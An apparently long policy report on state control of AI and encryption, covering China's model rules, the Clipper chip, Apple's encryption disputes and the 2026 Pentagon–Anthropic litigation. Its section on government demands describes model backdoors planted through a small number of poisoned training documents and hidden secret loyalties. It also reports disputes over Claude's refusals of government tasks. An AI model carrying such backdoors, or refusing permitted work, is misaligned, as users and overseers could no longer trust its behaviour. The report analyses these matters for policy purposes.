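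The evidence supports a modest version of the entrenchment argument, which is that the rules stop a popular new technology from weakening controls the party already had. People can still organise a petition without a chatbot, and none of these studies measures whether refusals reduce protest or change opinions. Liu and colleagues note that rulers learn about grievances from the criticism they tolerate, so broad refusals may even hurt the party.

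### What would be dangerous in any country

Requiring approval before release would be risky anywhere if officials could add vague categories to the tests. "Harming the national image" can mean whatever a government wants, and a company that needs approval has little reason to argue. A US release review would carry the same risk if it began to cover political content. Penalizing companies mainly for allowing too much also encourages them to block lawful speech, whatever the country's constitution.

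Two other features would transfer easily. Providers must report users who break the law, so the safety of this duty depends on what the law prohibits. The rules also don't cover the state's internal use of AI, so they restrict citizens' use of models much more than police use.

Other parts of the system depend on one-party rule. The CAC is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Chinese courts do not strike down national rules for violating free speech, whereas an American company could challenge a ban on subversive answers in court and would probably win. Chinese newspapers cannot campaign against the filing system, and voters cannot remove the people who run it. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so many users cannot easily switch to a foreign model.

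That protection is weaker when the government is a customer. The US contract clause already lets agencies test for "unsolicited ideological content", and a vendor may prefer to adjust its model rather than sue its customer. Regulators could make political requirements easier to spot by publishing their test categories and scoring dangerous abilities separately from opinions. China's pass mark combines the two, so an outsider who learns that a chatbot failed cannot tell whether it explained how to make a bomb or how to organise a petition.

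## State access to encrypted data, from the Clipper chip to Apple

China's filing system makes companies control what their models tell users, while democratic governments have more often asked technology companies for a way to read what users write and store. Most of the resulting disputes concern encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials want a way to read encrypted data, known as exceptional access, so that they can carry out warrants. Since the early 1990s, many engineers have objected that criminals and spies would use it too. A government that wanted special access to a frontier model would face some of the same objections.

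### Key escrow and the Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone. US officials feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and eavesdropping service, hurriedly designed an alternative. The Clinton administration announced the result, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. It used a strong, secret cipher called Skipjack and let the government decrypt calls through key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and the government agreed to buy many of the devices.

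The cryptographer Matt Blaze was then starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. As Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), two Clipper chips had to exchange a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, before they could communicate. The field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that conversation and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that let the receiving chip detect errors and tampering. The chip encrypted the conversation key with its own "unit key", then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips shared.

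Agents with a warrant would record the call along with its access field. They would use the family key to read the serial number and send it to two escrow agencies. Each agency held a share of the unit key that was useless without the other share. The agents would then combine the shares to unlock the conversation key and decrypt the call.

Splitting the unit key between two agencies prevented a thief or corrupt official at one of them from using it alone. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. But both answered to the president, so splitting the key offered much less protection against a president who wanted to eavesdrop on his opponents.

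In 1994 Blaze investigated how the chips made sure users sent the access field. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid field, but it did not have the other chip's serial number or unit key, so it could test only the checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could therefore try random fields on his own chip until it accepted one, then send that field instead of the real one. The other chip would decrypt the call, but agents who intercepted it would recover nothing useful. The search took about 40 minutes on the card Blaze was testing. With a 32-bit checksum, it would have taken about five years.

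NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications that agencies could lawfully tap. But Blaze had found that the people police most wanted to tap could keep the NSA's cipher and disable the government's access, which defeated the purpose of the chip. He had not found a way for strangers to eavesdrop on Clipper calls.

By 1996 the initiative was effectively dead, according to the law firm history *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026). Blaze's flaw was one reason, but *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was industry's warning that key escrow would limit the US technology sector's growth abroad. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. As with the GSA's contract clause thirty years later, companies' commercial interests helped to limit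 what the state could demand.

### How spies used wiretap systems

Congress did secure access to telephone networks through the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires phone companies to design their networks so that they can carry out lawful wiretaps. The act doesn't require them to decrypt messages when only the customer has the key. It also requires a company employee to take part in activating any tap inside the company's premises, so police cannot switch on taps from their own offices, and someone outside government has an opportunity to refuse.

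In Greece, intruders used this kind of system to spy on the government. From 2004 to 2005 they listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and senior ministers. Vodafone's exchanges, made by Ericsson, came with software for lawful wiretaps, but Vodafone had not bought the component that let staff order and track taps. The intruders secretly activated the tapping functions and sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid phones. Vodafone discovered this only after Ericsson investigated a fault with text messages. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy in Athens.

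A larger case came to light in the United States in 2024. Hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecommunications companies. In November, US agencies said the hackers had stolen call records, accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. Wiretap law was only part of the problem, because phone companies keep call records for their own purposes. In December, US cybersecurity officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

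Outsiders carried out both intrusions, but authorised users can also abuse wiretaps. In 1963 the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, approved an FBI request to tap Martin Luther King's phones.

### The general argument over exceptional access

The best-known technical case against exceptional access is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other security experts, including Blaze. It points out that well-designed systems delete the key to a conversation soon after using it, so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Escrow would require someone to keep those keys, or a key that could recover them. Exceptional access would also make systems more complex, and engineers would have to implement it correctly across thousands of products whose interactions nobody has tested. Whoever held the keys would become an obvious target. Earlier that year,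 the US government had discovered that hackers had stolen millions of people's personal records from its personnel office.

The group also asked which governments would get access. A company that decrypts messages for American police will find it hard to refuse Chinese police, who can also produce lawful orders. The group said that officials had not specified what they wanted precisely enough for anyone to assess it. It did not prove that a safe design is impossible.

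Governments reply that a warrant has always let police search a house or open a letter, but that encryption can keep police from reading data even when they have a warrant. In April 2015 someone shot and killed Brittney Mills, a pregnant woman in Louisiana. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone, but police could not unlock the phone, and the murder was still unsolved when Congress debated encryption a year later. The Manhattan district attorney reported that his office had failed to open 111 iPhones in about a year.

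Counts of locked phones are a poor guide to how many crimes go unsolved, because police often have other evidence. The counts have also been wrong. The FBI said it could not open nearly 7,800 devices in its 2017 financial year, then admitted it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Online child abuse is the hardest part of the governments' case to answer. If only a user's devices hold the encryption keys, a company can't check for abuse images on its servers, so it would have to scan files on the devices before they are encrypted. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the following year after criticism, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

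In 2018 two senior technical specialists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an essay in favour of lawful access. They argued that the alternative, hacking suspects' devices, gives governments a reason to keep software flaws secret when they should report them. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a group chat. The messages would stay encrypted, but the company would have to change its app to hide the investigator.

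The engineers' argument is strongest against requiring a means of access in every user's device, and weaker when police already have one suspect's phone and a warrant to search it.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

A married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, and the FBI recovered the husband's county-issued iPhone. The phone imposed delays between wrong guesses at its passcode and might erase its data after ten. Without these limits, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, at 80 milliseconds each. The FBI could not load software to remove the limits by itself, because an iPhone accepts only system software with Apple's digital signature. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write that software. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to help them exercise their powers.

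Apple refused. It argued that other authorities would demand the same tool, and that nobody could guarantee the tool would stay under control. The company estimated that the work would take six to ten employees up to four weeks, so the main practical obstacle was that Apple was unwilling to do it. Some of its engineers told the New York Times that they might resign if Apple ordered them to do the work.

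The FBI dropped the case in March after an outside contractor got into the phone through existing bugs, as Semafor notes in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the bureau had not pursued every option before officials told the court that only Apple could help.

No appeals court decided whether the government could compel a company to weaken its own product. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request, concluding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

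### Britain's secret order to Apple

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue a "technical capability notice" that requires a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. A judicial commissioner, who has to be a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice, and officials still need separate authority to obtain anyone's data. The company must not reveal the notice without permission.

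In January 2025, Apple received a British order concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on users' own devices. Apple cannot read the protected data, even if a court orders it to. *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K* quotes a Washington Post report that the order demanded a "blanket capability" and had no known precedent in major democracies. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a later court filing said the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

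Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain in February 2025. That appears to have satisfied the order as it applied to British users, because Apple holds the keys to their ordinary iCloud backups. The withdrawal also left those users more exposed to anyone who might steal the keys.

The US government then objected on behalf of Americans. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to their data. According to the digital rights group EFF (2025), the Financial Times then reported that Britain had issued a second order in September, limited to British users. British officials told the newspaper that the US government was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order. US pressure had protected users outside Britain but left Britons to rely on their own courts and Parliament.

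Those courts spent much of the next year deciding how much the public could know. The Home Office first argued that even the existence of Apple's legal challenge must stay secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected that argument in April 2025. It later dismissed the challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. She had argued that confirmation would harm national security, but *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) points out that she had produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures did any damage.

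The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). The judges also quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. If they are right, a secrecy rule meant to protect British investigations also kept information from American legislators.

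Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) reports the government's defence. A spokesperson said that officials never have direct access to a company's systems, and that elected governments and independent judges, not company boards, should make these decisions. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but voters cannot hold ministers to account for an order whose existence ministers refused to confirm for almost two years.

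### What a state might ask of an AI developer

When the Pentagon demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude, several writers compared the dispute with the one over encryption. Galligan argues in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* that a version of Claude without its restrictions would resemble a backdoor, because once it existed, others could steal it, copy it or demand one of their own. Lee and colleagues think the stakes are higher with AI, because a backdoored phone reveals what someone said, whereas a compromised AI system makes decisions.

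A government could demand at least four different things from a developer, and each has a rough precedent.

| Demand | What officials could do with it | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | Find out what people ask, plan and believe | Britain's order to Apple |
| A version without safeguards | Get help that the public model refuses to give | The software the FBI wanted from Apple |
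| The model's weights (its trained parameters) | Run and retrain the model out of the developer's sight | Apple's source code and signing key, which prosecutors suggested in 2016 they might seek |
| A hidden change to the public model | Monitor or influence everyone who uses it | The GCHQ specialists' hidden chat participant |

Users' conversations with AI fit the comparison best. The main difference is that most AI companies can already read them, so a government needs only a legal order or the company's cooperation. Police have begun to receive reports drawn from chatbot logs. An AI assistant can also weaken encryption elsewhere. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) warns that if an assistant can read someone's encrypted messages to help them, others could use the same access to track that person.

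A version of a model without safeguards would immediately help a government with surveillance or hacking that the ordinary version refuses. Its usefulness would depend on how many tasks the developer had blocked, and on whether the developer could still see what officials did with it. A government with the model's weights would have more freedom, because it could remove refusals itself, train the model to obey one leader, and keep using it after the developer objected. It would still need computing power and engineers, some of whom might refuse to help.

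A hidden change to a model could affect the most people. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes three kinds. A political bias is fairly easy to detect in ordinary tests. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Anthropic researchers planted one with just 250 malicious documents in the training data. A secret loyalty, which Forethought also fears, would need no trigger, but Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities for it.

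Banerjee and Aarne worry mainly about foreign states, company insiders and terrorists who tamper with a model without permission. A developer's own government might not need to hide a change from the company if it could order the company to make it. Employees would then know about the change, and one of them might tell a journalist, though a secrecy rule like Britain's would make that much riskier.

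### Where the comparison breaks down

A leaked encryption key exposes messages people have already written, whereas a model without safeguards gives its holder abilities they may not have had before, such as writing software to break into an opponent's computer. A company can replace a leaked key to protect later messages, though anyone with the leaked key can still read earlier messages they recorded. Nobody can recall copied model weights, but they become less valuable as better models appear.

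Galligan's argument also applies less neatly to AI than he suggests. Every Clipper device contained a way in for the government, so a flaw or a stolen key could have affected every user. A special model on a classified network does not weaken the model that the public uses. Someone might steal the special model, but the more direct danger is that officials with authorized access use it against opponents, which better security would not prevent.

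Encryption can also restrict the company that made it. Under Advanced Data Protection, Apple can't decrypt a user's stored data because it does not have the keys, although it could ship new software that collected them. The passcode limits on the San Bernardino iPhone were weaker because they were rules in software, and Apple could have written a version without them. AI safeguards resemble those limits because training can remove refusals as well as add them, and a developer has no key it could discard to make removal impossible.

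Galligan accepts that AI restrictions are fuzzier than encryption, but thinks this makes exceptions more dangerous because each one makes further demands more likely. Rozenshtein thinks courts may be reluctant to make a company retrain a model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, whereas a government that wants different contract terms can say it is asking for an existing one. But he adds that a threat can work without a court's approval if the company believes it.

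A developer's control over its model also has limits. Anthropic told a US appeals court that it can't monitor, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. It therefore can't enforce its rules on a version the military already has, though it can decline to supply the next one.

When an AI model runs on a company's own servers, the state could also demand that the company cut off a user's access. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, an association of technology auditors, notes that a provider can withdraw access to cloud AI entirely. An opposition party that relied on a commercial model could therefore lose it overnight. In the 1990s, by contrast, people could keep using encryption software they had already downloaded, whatever the government later decided.

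The outcome of the encryption disputes is also hard to apply directly to AI policy. Strong encryption is now available to almost everyone, and most of the engineers who fought for it consider that a success. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, advises caution about copying that approach for AI that is easy to obtain and could do great harm. An unrestricted AI model could help someone attack a power grid, which an encrypted phone cannot do by itself.

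Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, runs AI requests on Apple's servers and is meant to make hidden changes to the software on those servers harder. Users' devices will send data only to servers that prove they are running software Apple has listed publicly. If other developers listed their models in the same way, outsiders could see when a model had changed. They would still have to test it to learn what the change did, and the list would not show them anything about a separate copy on a government network.

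## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026: who limits military use

The US military has used a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Because Anthropic cannot control a model once the military has deployed it, the company has relied mainly on contract terms to limit military use. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop the last two of those limits. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that declaration was legal.

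### The contract and its two exclusions

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

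Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public, and allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding to fire.

In the autumn of 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The General Services Administration proposed similar terms for civilian agencies two months later.

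Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the exclusions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons, an objection that better models might remove. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and this objection would grow stronger as Claude improved.

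### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

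Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to put them ahead of other work, and a company that wilfully disobeys can face criminal charges. In 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. The act matters because presidents have little power to commandeer a company without a law that allows it. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

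It is unclear whether the act can force a company to sell on terms it does not offer. Rozenshtein distinguishes demanding new contract terms from demanding a retrained model. That distinction would have helped the Pentagon, because it already had Claude and mainly wanted Anthropic to delete two exclusions. If Claude's training had also made it refuse the work, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's researchers to retrain it.

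Hegseth did not carry out this threat. Lin observed that his two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that period. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On its face, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

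### What the label does

A supply chain risk label lets the Pentagon exclude a company from supplying sensitive information systems, either directly or through other contractors. Hegseth formally applied the label to Anthropic on 3 March under two laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
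| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Who hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin ruled against the label on 27 August | The court upheld the label on 25 September |

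Section 3252 gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' business unrelated to the systems the section covers. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban on commercial activity.

Michael gave the reasons for the label in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced it. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after the label became official, he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

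### Lin's ruling: unlawful retaliation

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them five months later. Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its public statements in his memo as evidence that the Pentagon could not trust it. No official had called the two exclusions a security risk in the about two years they had been in force.

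Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected the Pentagon's main technical error, the belief that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. The government dropped that claim within weeks and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

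She read § 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure, which requires a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Lin did not rule that it had to accept Anthropic's limits. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

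### The appeals court's ruling: a lawful exclusion

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court. Its analysis, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), explains that the majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the act's verbs. To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. The majority based its decision on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

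*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that there had been a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation. On free speech, the judges concluded that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. They also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

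The evidence about Claude's refusals is weaker than it sounds. In one incident that Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the military's use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the label that the company had no objection. Claude's training can still make it refuse a lawful order, and a military planner would reasonably want to know when it might do so.

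Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 act as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would certainly count as a risk. Her reading is more natural, because the act's list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and "otherwise manipulate" presumably refers to something similar. Nearly every software licence restricts what the customer may do, so the majority's reading gives a secretary wide discretion over whom to exclude.

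### How both rulings can stand

The two courts were reviewing different orders under different laws. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that Lin could not review the order under the 2018 act because challenges to it go to the D.C. Circuit. Appeals from Lin's decisions go to the Ninth Circuit. The two readings of the statutes are also compatible, since an American company that bargains openly may be "any person" without being "an adversary".

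Anthropic therefore had to win both cases to remove the label, and it has won only one. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

The free speech findings are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging the same officials' motives in the same week. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Refusing to take part in something is not necessarily speech, so the government can punish a refusal without automatically violating the First Amendment. But in insulting Anthropic, Trump and Hegseth came close to admitting that they also disliked what it was saying. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin left open whether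 a company's decisions about how customers may use its technology are protected speech. If the administration had excluded Anthropic without the insults, the company would have had a much weaker case.

The appeals court was also more willing to defer to the military. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

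On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

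### Who should decide

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises its argument that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. AFPI also argues that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates a risk in combat even if it never intends sabotage. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception, which an officer facing an incoming missile would not have time to do.

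The argument also applies to suppliers whose politics Anthropic's supporters would dislike. If every developer could impose its own limits, a company opposed to an alliance might refuse to let a future president use its models to help defend an ally. AI companies' executives are also unelected, and Cotra fears they could gain a good deal of power if the army came to depend on them.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. His side's best argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the executive interprets the law for itself. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told a senator that it bought Americans' phone location data and searched it without warrants. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get such records from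 phone companies, but the agency concluded that the ruling did not apply to data bought commercially. An AI model could combine data bought this way into a profile of almost anyone.

There is even less law on autonomous weapons. The main US limit has been a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the defense secretary can rewrite it. A contract that permits any lawful use therefore lets the Pentagon expand the permitted uses itself.

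Anthropic's supporters add that punishing one company for refusing discourages others from doing so. In the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

The government's argument about accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed it could do, but a poor reason to tell boot makers not to use Claude. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon needed the label to keep Claude out of subcontractors' products, but Michael did not mention this in his memo, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

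### What rivals accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work a few days earlier. OpenAI published parts of its agreement, which allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety systems and keep its models in the cloud, where it has more control over them. After criticism, it added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo that Lin describes, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

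OpenAI's approach has one practical advantage, because a developer that runs the model itself can sometimes stop a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic could only trust the Pentagon to keep its word. But limits that refer to current law and policy are much less useful if the government changes the policy.

### How long a supplier's terms can hold

The main weakness of contract terms as a check is that the Pentagon can easily replace a company that refuses its demands. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers have good enough models and that each independently has a 50% chance of refusing a given demand. All four would refuse, leaving the Pentagon without a supplier, about 6% of the time. If fear of punishment cut each company's chance of refusing to 20%, all four would refuse about once in 600 times.

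Companies do not decide independently. If employees at different companies agree, a shared refusal is more likely than these numbers imply. The briefs from OpenAI and Google staff are some evidence that many employees do agree. OpenAI and Google still dealt with the Pentagon, or at least did not join Anthropic's refusal.

A supplier has more leverage when its model is clearly better than the alternatives. In April 2026, while the label under the 2018 act was in force, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began using it. But a large lead also gives the government more reason to compel the company, and the Defense Production Act is most useful against a supplier that nobody can replace. The government can also pressure a developer outside procurement, as it did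 in June 2026 with an order suspending access to Anthropic's models.

Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It could take that risk because it was growing quickly, but a smaller company that relied on military contracts probably could not.

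The court record does not show that the Pentagon was planning either of the uses that Anthropic excluded, so the terms may never have prevented anything. But they forced officials to ask for broader permission, and the public learned what officials had asked for and what happened to Anthropic after it refused. Contract terms end when the government changes supplier, while a law against AI-assisted mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

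## The US review of frontier models before release, 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how one customer could use Claude. In June 2026 the Trump administration also began to influence when the public could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order issued that month describes the government's review of new models as voluntary and does not authorise licensing. Within weeks, Anthropic had withdrawn a model because the Commerce Department restricted it, and OpenAI had held one back at officials' request.

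### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It was also the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network that the UK AI Security Institute had built as a test. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. At first, the two companies chose the participants themselves.

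The administration had promised not to interfere with the AI industry, but Mythos changed its approach. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures. Later that month Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). By the time he signed one on 2 June, the government's period of early access had been cut from 90 days to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

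Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design the review within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

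The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though they are often described as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have a model to themselves. A developer and the government could agree never to release a model more widely. Officials would have a model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, which is a brief, legal form of the exclusive access that Forethought fears. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the model during that time.

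### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. The government had helped test Fable 5, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

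Three days later, on a Friday, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited export regulations that let Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

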